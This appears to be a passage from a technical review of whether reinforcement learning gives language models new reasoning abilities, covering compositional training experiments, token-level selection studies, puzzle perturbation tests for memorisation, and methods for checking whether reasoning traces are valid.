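In *Select and Improve* (June 2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve individual problems, then applied GRPO to chains of three to five problems, each using the answer to the one before. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, where results wrap around after 10, with made-up symbols in place of the digits so that the model can't rely on the arithmetic it learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to the longer chains only if the SFT data had included some two-part chains. Otherwise, accuracy did not improve at all, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The researchers note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

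### What the base model has to have already

Qu proposes that both results can be right because they start from models in different states. He distinguishes whether the model ever writes a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts from whether it can carry out each necessary step when told to. A model that does both needs only amplification. A model that knows the steps but never completes a solution has a composition problem, and one that lacks a step has to acquire it first.

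To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. The test problems combined two to four operations. Some models also saw 100 or 300 worked combinations during SFT. Qu then trained all the models with the same GRPO procedure, which rewarded a solution only if every step was correct.

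The table shows models that had learned both operations almost perfectly. Each figure after training is an average over three runs.

| Model | Worked combinations | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
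| | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% | 7.3% | 32.2% |
| | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% | 53.3% | 97.1% |

The two Qwen models could perform both operations but never combined them correctly, so they received no reward. After being given a hundred worked combinations, they succeeded a few times, and reinforcement learning built on these successes. It also raised pass@64 considerably, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found at large k. When the model was already good, as Qwen3 was after 300 combinations, more of the gain was at pass@1.

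Gemma seems to be an exception to the rule, since it improved without any worked combinations. Qu later found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to improve. This explanation is plausible, but Qu found it only after seeing the result, and the planned measurement on test problems had predicted failure.

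Testing individual steps predicted improvement less well. Models that had practised only F, plus 300 combinations, improved to between 17% and 40% after reinforcement learning, even though they had failed almost every direct test of G beforehand. They had, however, occasionally used G correctly inside a longer solution. Qu accepts that he has not shown that testing the steps separately predicts anything beyond what pass@k does.

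### How far the results fit together

Most of these results suggest that some rollouts must succeed for training to work. Cheng and colleagues' model met this condition easily, and Qu's Gemma model barely met it. Training may have failed in *Select and Improve* because the jump from single problems to chains of three or more left no correct rollouts to learn from, whereas Yuan and colleagues' models began with a simpler composition. This is a guess, but it could easily be tested by sampling the model repeatedly on three-part chains before training.

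It also matters whether reinforcement learning itself includes combined problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills without combining them. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but the improvement mostly did not carry over to problems that needed both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with data structures such as lists and search trees. They trained some copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on whole sequences of operations. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, while training on sequences helped with both.

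Part of this gap may come from compounding errors rather than difficulty combining skills. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time will get 30 in a row right only 21% of the time. He and colleagues give this as one of two explanations. The other is that a sequence leads to intermediate states that did not occur when the model was trained on single operations.

Training on small combined problems can prepare a model for larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the other, and trained models on these pairs. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*,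 reused Yuan and colleagues' string tasks and left one skill out of reinforcement learning. Adding problems that combined this skill with others reversed the resulting loss in performance, but adding problems that used it alone did not.

If a model never succeeds on combined problems, the developer can write a few worked examples or have the model help produce them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer the parts of a problem, then assembled those answers into a training target for the whole. A short round of SFT on these targets could get reinforcement learning started where direct attempts rarely succeeded. Any mistakes in the parts carry over into the target. In a navigation task, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on layouts of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% averaged only 19.4%.

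These conditions explain much of the disagreement, but the evidence for them comes mostly from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with clean, known steps. Real problems can be divided in many ways, so it is hard to establish outside a synthetic task that a model already had the component skills. Someone training a model on logic puzzles can still benefit from including some small combinations of the skills the larger puzzles will need.

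### Selection within a single solution

Better selection can improve results a great deal. In a second experiment in *Select and Improve*, the model learned one or both of two methods for the same arithmetic problems: working forward from the starting value and working backward from the result. In some problems, the model had to find the result from the starting value, which suits the forward method. In others, it had to find the starting value from the result, which suits the backward method.

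| Methods in the SFT data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

At first, the model with both methods chose between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to match the method to the problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, but the models got better at using the ones they had. The backward-only model rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suit its method, but it improved only when the training problems were longer than those in SFT.

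Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied selection at the level of single tokens. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base by GRPO, which raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, running both models on the text so far at each position. If the most likely next token was the same for both, the base model sampled as usual. If it differed, they inserted the trained model's choice, and the base model continued from there.

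The models' choices differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

Every assisted solution began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with this word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. That part of the gain cannot be a new mathematical skill, because one fixed word contains no mathematics. It is more like the prompt effects that inflated gains in *Spurious Rewards*, and a well-prompted baseline would have removed it.

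The later choices added another 5.2 points, and simple rules could not imitate them. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, so the team inserted the word automatically at likely places, but accuracy fell to 4.5%. In the assisted solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait". The improvement came from the trained model's choice of word at each point.

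| Change to the base model | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Forced "Wait" at likely places | 4.5% |
| Forced "Alright" at the start | 13.2% |
| "Alright", plus the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Fully trained model | 19.3% |

In the experiment, the base model wrote 96% of the text, so it is hard to argue that training taught the model to carry out many new kinds of step. The results also count against the simplest version of the selection view, in which training just makes the base model's likely solutions even likelier. When the team tried this with a sampling method that favours high-probability solutions, it gave a small improvement on MATH-500 and no consistent gain on the AIME. The useful choices depended on something the model had learned from rewards.

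But assisted solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so even at 4% the trained model stepped in about 250 times per solution. In a Knights and Knaves trace, one token can decide which character to make an assumption about, or whether the model checks a contradiction or continues without checking it, and the rest of the trace depends on the result. Choosing where to check is a skill in the ordinary sense, even if the base model can carry out the check once it has started.

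The results with many attempts leave open whether training added new abilities. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, the convergence Yue and colleagues had described. The assisted base model solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically clear, but its lead over the base model was not (confidence interval −0.3 to 10.7 points). Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the trained model found solutions the base model could never write, and they note that the assisted version runs both models at every step. Combining the trained model's choices with the base model's greater variety kept most of the accuracy while losing fewer of the rare solutions, so those choices were evidently more useful than the trained model's own coverage suggested.

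## Changing the puzzle to expose memorised patterns

A model can score highly on a type of puzzle it has practised by using a general method, a stored answer or a narrow template. An experimenter can test which one it used by changing the puzzle, since a general method should still work after changes that make the other two fail.

### What each kind of change tests

The table shows common changes to the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, in which Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. The reordering and the altered statement come from Xie and colleagues, who trained the Logic-RL model.

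| Change | Example | Correct answer | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | The same, in the new words | Reliance on familiar wording |
| Reordering | Oliver speaks before Zoey | The same | Reliance on the order of statements |
| Altering one statement | Zoey now says "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight" | Both are knaves | A stored answer, or a match on the puzzle's general look |
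| Adding people | A third character makes a statement | Depends on the statement | A method tied to certain sizes, or more chances for error |
| Altering the rules | Knights now lie and knaves tell the truth | Both are knights | Use of the usual rules instead of the stated ones |
| Removing the solution | Oliver now says "Oliver is a knave" | None, since neither type can say this | A habit of always producing an answer |
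| Changing the domain | A mathematics contest | Depends on the problem | Skills that apply only to puzzles |

Changing a statement in a puzzle exposes a memorised answer only if the correct answer changes too. The experimenter therefore has to solve the new puzzle with a program and check that it still has exactly one solution. The new puzzle should also be about as hard as the original. Adding people makes a puzzle longer, so when Logic-RL's accuracy fell to 0.67 on eight-person puzzles, the drop could have come from a weaker method or from more chances to make a mistake.

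A fair test of Logic-RL's model on impossible puzzles would have to offer "no solution" as an option, because the answer format requires a role for every character and training never rewarded the model for reporting a contradiction. With board games, researchers can also rotate or reflect the board, as in the Tic-Tac-Toe study in "Reading the computation inside the model".

### The memorisation score

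Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, combined accuracy and robustness to small changes in one number. (The first author is Chulin Xie, while Tian Xie led the work on Logic-RL.) Their memorisation score is

M = A × (1 − C)

where A is the model's accuracy on the original puzzles and C is the consistency ratio, the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a change. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a consistency ratio of 0.6, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Out of 100 puzzles, such a model solves 90 and still solves 54 of them after the change. The other 36 make up the score.

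A low score can mean only that a model solves few puzzles, since a model that solves none scores zero. A model that solves 30 puzzles out of 100 and then fails all 30 after the change scores 0.30, which is a better score than the model above gets. The score therefore has to appear alongside the accuracy.

The score also reflects ordinary unreliability. Suppose a model uses a sound method but slips often enough to get only 80% of puzzles right, changed or not. Its score will be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, although it has memorised nothing. One remedy is to also compute the score on fresh puzzles of the same size. If the score is much higher on the training puzzles, the excess is evidence of memorisation.

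### Models that memorised and generalised

Chulin Xie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on Knights and Knaves. They trained a separate copy of each model for each puzzle size, usually on 1,000 puzzles, and used only the answers for some copies but included worked solutions for others. GPT-4o-mini learned to answer nearly all of its three-person and five-person training puzzles. Memorisation scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on test puzzles, and reached about 0.5 on the eight-person ones.

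Changing a puzzle's logic usually lowered accuracy more than rewording it did. The exception was a rewording that defined knights as liars, where accuracy was close to zero. The researchers suggest that the models ignored the new definition because they associated knights with honesty.

The same models also got better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on the other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Neither blind guessing nor recalling stored answers could produce that result.

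As training continued, Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose, but the model failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved once they were changed. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. If accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.95 while the share falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.40 to about 0.48. A rising score therefore doesn't mean that a model is getting worse at handling changes.

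In another experiment, every training answer had at least one role wrong. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, possibly because the wrong answers usually had some roles right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve on five-person puzzles when every answer was wrong, but it could improve when half or fewer were wrong.

These are 2024 models trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments show that a model can both memorise its training set and learn something general from it.

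### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected solutions

Tian Xie and colleagues used this score to compare reinforcement learning with a form of SFT. For the SFT runs, they sampled solutions from the original model and trained on the shortest correct ones. They then altered or reordered the statements in the training puzzles to measure memorisation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) slightly improved accuracy on unseen puzzles, while the memorisation score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning led to higher accuracy on unseen puzzles, and the memorisation score rose very little or fell. At the same memorisation score, the model trained by reinforcement learning was far more accurate on unseen puzzles than the SFT model.

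The paper summarises this as "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes", which is broader than the experiment supports. The original model rarely solved large puzzles, so its correct solutions probably came mostly from easy ones, and keeping the shortest may have favoured solutions that skipped steps. Reinforcement learning kept sampling new solutions from an improving model. SFT on better data can generalise well, as Chulin Xie and colleagues found with their 10,000 puzzles. A closer comparison would, like STaR, select new solutions for SFT as the model improved.

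### Transfer from puzzles to contest mathematics

Tian Xie and colleagues also tested their model on mathematics contest problems, which it was not trained on. They report relative improvements of 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and 38% on AMC problems from 2022 and 2023. They plot the underlying scores during training but do not list them, which makes the 125% hard to interpret. It means the final score was 2.25 times the starting score, which could be a rise from 4% to 9% or from 20% to 45%.

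The puzzles contain no geometry or number theory, so training on them can't have taught the model the mathematics it needed for the contests. If the gain is real, the model must have become better at using knowledge it already had. The researchers think it learned general habits such as checking its work and trying alternatives. That is plausible, but longer responses or better formatting could also explain the gain. Training made the responses much longer, and the untrained model might also have done better on the contests if prompted to write more.

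The choice of model and contests adds to the doubt, because Wu and colleagues found that a model from the same family could complete some AMC problems from memory. To show how much of the gain came from learning to solve the puzzles, researchers could train the same starting model on the same puzzles with random rewards, then test both trained versions on contests held after the starting model's release.

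### Familiar games with unfamiliar rules

Knights and Knaves is only one game, and its rules are simple. In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2025) changed ten games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi. They compared their benchmark's 5,250 changed puzzles with 1,389 ordinary ones. Some changed puzzles are larger or have weaker clues, some look different or have new rules, and some have no solution.

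Liang and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Every model did worse on the changed puzzles. In their slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, they reported an average accuracy of about 64% on the ordinary puzzles and 35% on the changed ones. GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b were the most accurate, and Kimi-K2-Instruct had the largest drop.

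That average combines harder puzzles with merely unfamiliar ones. To separate the two, the researchers used regression to estimate the effect of each kind of change on the open models.

| Game | Change | Estimated effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Binario | More empty cells | −74.1 |
| Zebra puzzles | Looser clues | −33.6 |
| Minesweeper | Numbers count clusters of mines instead of single mines | −29.6 |
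| Sudoku | Irregular regions, or letters instead of digits | −23.1 |
| Sudoku | Extra rules, such as no repeats on the diagonals | −14.0 |
| Hitori | Numbers encrypted as letters | −4.4 |
| Minesweeper | Letters instead of digits | −0.1 |

The biggest drop came from a larger search space, which would make the puzzle harder for anyone. Swapping digits for letters in Minesweeper made no detectable difference, and the small drop in Hitori was not statistically significant. Both changes should have lowered performance if the models had depended on the exact look of these puzzles. The Sudoku estimates are less stable. The effect of irregular regions and letters more than doubles, to −51.8 points, when the analysis leaves out puzzles with several changes at once.

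The Minesweeper clusters are the best evidence that new rules reduce accuracy even when they don't make a puzzle harder. These puzzles have more clues than usual, and a conventional solver needs fewer decisions to finish them, yet accuracy fell by about 30 points. But a solver's decision count may not measure how hard a puzzle is for a language model. Liang and colleagues point out that the model has to track which mines touch each other, which is more work than counting them.

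The researchers' error analysis only partly supports their conclusion that the models rely heavily on memorised stereotypes. They took 50 wrong answers from each of four models and had three other models classify the mistakes. People settled the cases where all three disagreed. For gpt-oss-120b, 18% of the errors came from misunderstanding the puzzle or applying an unsuitable, often more familiar, strategy, compared with 38% from invented facts and 28% from trying to search too many possibilities. The share of misunderstandings and misapplied strategies did rise on the changed puzzles. The open models also had at most 32,768 tokens for their reasoning, and an unfinished trace counted as a failure, so some of the drop on larger puzzles may come from running out of tokens.

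Counting correct answers is not enough for puzzles with no solution. When gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B correctly called a puzzle unsolvable, they usually gave a sound reason. MiniMax-M1, a weaker model, more often said so after simply failing to find an answer. A tester should therefore also ask the model to show the contradiction that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

### When traces help with longer problems

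Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that whether a general method helps a model with larger puzzles depends on the task. Tests that use larger puzzles assume that it helps. The paper's dataset has over 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model had to decide whether a statement was true or false.

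The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each model from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families that they used, one to write the proof before answering and one to answer directly. They trained both versions on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs.

Each family of statements has a breadth, the number of different statements of a given size, and a depth, the number of steps needed to settle one. A boule, a round loaf, stands for broad, shallow tasks, and a baguette stands for narrow, deep ones.

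| Family of statements | Shape | Usually better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Broadest | Writing the proof |
| Statements built only from "if … then" | Broad | Writing the proof |
| Whether a statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Narrowest | Answering directly |
| The pigeonhole principle: more pigeons than holes means that some must share | Narrow and deepest | Answering directly |

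On the pigeonhole statements, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was up to 50 points more accurate when it answered directly than when it wrote a proof. This is surprising because written steps should help most on long step-by-step problems. The main reason seems to be that models often didn't finish their long proofs. Across the families, the models that wrote proofs generally made fewer outright misjudgements.

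The team trained one-layer transformers on a simpler task to see whether the pattern was limited to these proofs. The model sees B separate chains of symbols and must say whether one symbol leads to another. Training covers symbols that are close together, and testing covers those further apart. For models that answer directly, accuracy on distant pairs falls in proportion to 1/B², so doubling the number of chains cuts it to a quarter. Accuracy doesn't change with B for models that list the chain first. However, models that answer directly can learn longer chains. Their maximum chain length grows in proportion to the network's width, H, but only to √H for models that list the chain, because the useful symbol gets harder to pick out of a long list.

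The theory covers only this small task, and Tong and colleagues do not claim it fully explains the proof results. Their models also learned from fixed proofs, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model develop its own way of writing. A true-or-false question is also easier to answer with a shortcut than a puzzle with 256 possible answers.

The results still affect how to interpret tests with larger puzzles. A model can fail because it never finishes, even if it makes few mistakes, so testers should count unfinished traces separately from wrong answers. A model can also solve longer problems in a narrow family without writing any steps. Knights and Knaves is closer to the broad families, since the statement types that Chulin Xie and colleagues used allow about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles.

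### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), which made four puzzles steadily larger until the models failed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

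"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a standard model built on the same network. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models were more accurate on medium ones. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both. As puzzles neared the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began writing shorter traces, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or with a puzzle about swapping checkers.

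Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen made three main objections:

- Long solutions don't fit. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- Some puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and three seats, there is no solution, but the models still scored zero for not finding one.
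- Listing moves is a poor test of understanding. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This was a preliminary test with few trials.

Apple's researchers accepted part of this and revised their paper to drop the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. Neither change removes the main result. Most models failed before reaching nine disks, as Lawsen also acknowledges, and nine disks need only about 5,000 tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Most models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

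The program test is also inconclusive. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have recalled it. Writing the program shows that the model knows the procedure, but not that it can carry the procedure out, which is what Apple's test measured.

A small error rate per move could explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. The model is equally accurate on each move throughout, but a graph of completed puzzles would look like a sudden loss of ability. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 still failed, slightly earlier, when it always chose the most probable token. That rules out sampling as the main cause,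 but the most probable token can also be wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Error accumulation doesn't explain why it failed the shorter puzzle. The researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the model had seen few of them. This comparison is better evidence of reliance on familiar problems than the collapse on long puzzles is.

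All the models in this exchange date from mid-2025 or earlier. The open models in *HardcoreLogic* are somewhat later, but they still lost an estimated 22.5 points when the Tower of Hanoi appeared in an unfamiliar form. Bubeck says the problem had disappeared by GPT-5.5.

### The "mirage" argument and ARC-AGI-3

Two months after Apple's paper, Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) argued more generally, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, that a model writes traces resembling those in its training data, so its success depends on how much a new problem differs from that data. They trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, then changed the task, problem length or format. The models' reasoning, which they called "a brittle mirage", broke down on problems beyond the training data.

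When a model is trained from scratch, the experimenter knows exactly what it has seen. But the model also lacks the broad pretraining that might let it understand a new rule or format. Small pretrained models have done better in similar tests. In the Countdown experiments by Park and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use forms of solution that the researchers had withheld from its reinforcement learning. The models in *Boule or Baguette?* also handled proofs longer than any in their fine-tuning data when the family was broad.

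A defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that pretraining had already brought these problems within reach. But this argument risks explaining every result, because any success or failure can be attributed afterwards to how close the problem was to the training data. To make a prediction from the theory, researchers need a measure of distance they can compute before the test, like the coverage that Chang and colleagues defined. This is rarely possible for large models with undisclosed training data.

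Unfamiliar problems provide a rougher check for memorisation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

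These scores are evidence against the idea that language models in general fail as soon as a puzzle looks unfamiliar, and against applying either 2025 paper's conclusions to the strongest current models. They don't contradict the papers' findings about the models they tested, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one kind of logic puzzle may still be just as brittle. The 30-point gap between Astra's two results also shows how much the surrounding setup can affect scores. Developers also had eight months to prepare for this style of problem, so some of the improvement may come from practice with similar environments.

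## Checking whether the written steps are valid

Scoring only the answers does not show whether the argument is valid, either when training with an outcome reward or when testing on changed puzzles. The experimenter also has to check the steps, and on logic puzzles a program can do most of this checking.

### How a program checks a puzzle trace

The checker first translates each sentence of the trace into a formula. A character is a knight exactly when the character's statement is true. If William says "William is a knight and Chloe is a knight", the puzzle therefore supplies the premise

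W ↔ (W ∧ C)

where W means "William is a knight", C means "Chloe is a knight", ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". The checker also has to keep track of suppositions. After "suppose William is a knight", everything the model derives holds only under that supposition.

The checker then tests each step. A claim follows from some premises if no assignment of roles makes all the premises true and the claim false. Even with eight characters, the checker can try every assignment. Finally, it compares the model's answer with the roles that the trace has established outside any supposition.

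If a step may draw on all the statements at once, the checker will accept a trace that only lists the correct roles, because each puzzle has exactly one solution and every true claim about who is a knight follows from the full set of statements. The checker therefore has to limit what each step can use, for example to one character's statement plus earlier conclusions. How much detail to demand is a judgement, and a strict limit will reject some sensible steps that combine two statements.

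### Two traces from Logic-RL

Xie and colleagues print part of their trained model's trace for this five-person puzzle:

- William: "William is a knight and Chloe is a knight."
- Chloe: "Lily is a knight."
- Lily: "William is a knave and Jack is a knight."
- Jack: "William is a knave."
- Logan: "Lily is a knave if and only if William is a knave."

The model starts by supposing that William is a knight. It writes that it can't yet determine the truth about Chloe, then concludes that William can't be a knight because that would lead to a contradiction. William is indeed a knave, but the model has not derived a contradiction. It has also missed a step that does follow, since William's statement would make Chloe a knight too. The missing argument takes three steps:

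| Step | Statement used | Assignments still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose William is a knight | none | 16 |
| Then Chloe is a knight | William's | 8 |
| Then Lily is a knight | Chloe's | 4 |
| Then William is a knave, which contradicts the supposition | Lily's | 0 |

When the model announced its contradiction, it had used only William's statement, and eight assignments were still possible.

William is a knave, so Jack's statement is true and Jack is a knight. That makes both halves of Lily's statement true, so Lily is a knight. Chloe said that Lily is a knight, so Chloe is a knight too. Logan's statement is false because William is a knave and Lily is not, so Logan is a knave. The table already contains the lines "Chloe is a knight" and "Lily is a knight", but they depended on a supposition that failed, so the solver has to derive them again.

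Later in the trace, the model tests whether Chloe is a knight and then lists this as determined. No justification appears, possibly because the printed version leaves out parts of the trace. The model then checks the statements against its proposed roles. If it checked all five statements, that alone would justify the answer, because the puzzle has only one solution. A checker should therefore report separately whether every step is valid and whether the valid steps are enough to establish the answer.

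Another excerpt in the paper, partly in Chinese, contains invalid reasoning. In a six-person puzzle, Jacob says that Benjamin is a knave and Sophia is a knight, and Benjamin says that if Sophia is a knight, Evelyn is too. The model supposes that Jacob is a knight, which makes Benjamin a knave. It then relies on Benjamin's statement anyway to conclude that Evelyn is a knight, and presents the result as settled without testing the supposition about Jacob. The puzzle has one solution, in which Jacob is the only knave. Xie and colleagues chose these excerpts to illustrate hesitation, self-checking and language switching, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model's steps are invalid.

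### Word problems with known dependencies

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, published in September 2026, does measure how often this happens, though in a different kind of model. It uses iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that Ye and colleagues designed for studying reasoning. One problem, slightly reworded, goes like this:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
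- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 22. A salt marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which wraps around to 16. The marsh therefore has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which wraps around to 14, and the walruses don't affect this total.

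For every problem, the generator stores a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The number of organs per manatee, for example, has arrows from ilea and salivary glands. A program parses the model's trace and compares it with this graph. The trace is valid if it passes four checks:

- It defines every quantity before using it.
- Each definition uses exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes.
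- The arithmetic is right.
- The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Suppose a model calculates the organs per manatee by adding the ilea to the number of manatees in the marsh instead of to the salivary glands. The number of manatees and the number of salivary glands are both 21, so the result is correct, but the step fails the check on inputs.

The program doesn't check which operation combines the inputs, so it can pass a wrong solution. In one case, the model had to multiply the number of each animal by the number of bones in that animal. It multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bone count and the number of lizards by the crocodile's, and got 22 instead of 20. The trace passed because it contained all the right inputs.

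The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. The test had 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answer and valid trace | 98.3% | 77.0% | 39.7% |
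| Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers (32%) had invalid traces. The share was about the same in a second training run, and doubling the length of training lowered it only to 29%.

Of these 750 traces, 352 did not parse, in one case because the model wrote a capital U after defining only a lower-case u. Another 14 had errors such as using a quantity before defining it. None had an arithmetic error. The remaining 384 had faults that could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. In 377 of them, a step used the wrong inputs. Most of these errors were harmless by luck. In 234 cases the wrong input led to the same value as the right one, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

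iGSM is unusually forgiving in this respect. A single zero wipes out everything multiplied by it, and a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. The 31.6% may therefore be higher than it would be in a task where errors usually spread to the answer. Knights and Knaves is forgiving too, since an unfounded claim about one character has a good chance of being true.

Larger models also reach correct answers through faulty steps. The 2025 survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* cites ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark in which the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad problems.

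### Whether short solutions show planning

Ye and colleagues found that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities that a question needs. They took this, along with evidence from probes of the models' activations, as a sign of planning. However, their training traces also contained only the necessary quantities. In the new paper, a model was trained on traces that computed everything, and only 40% of its own traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the standard model.

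In another test, the text of each problem stayed the same but the question asked about a different quantity. In 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question, so the model had partly learned to compute towards the usual endpoint. More than 90% of the traces still had no unnecessary steps, so this result weakens the case for planning but doesn't refute it.

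### Training on damaged traces

In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace. The model learned to write a block of scrambled tokens followed by normal sentences.

| Training traces | 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
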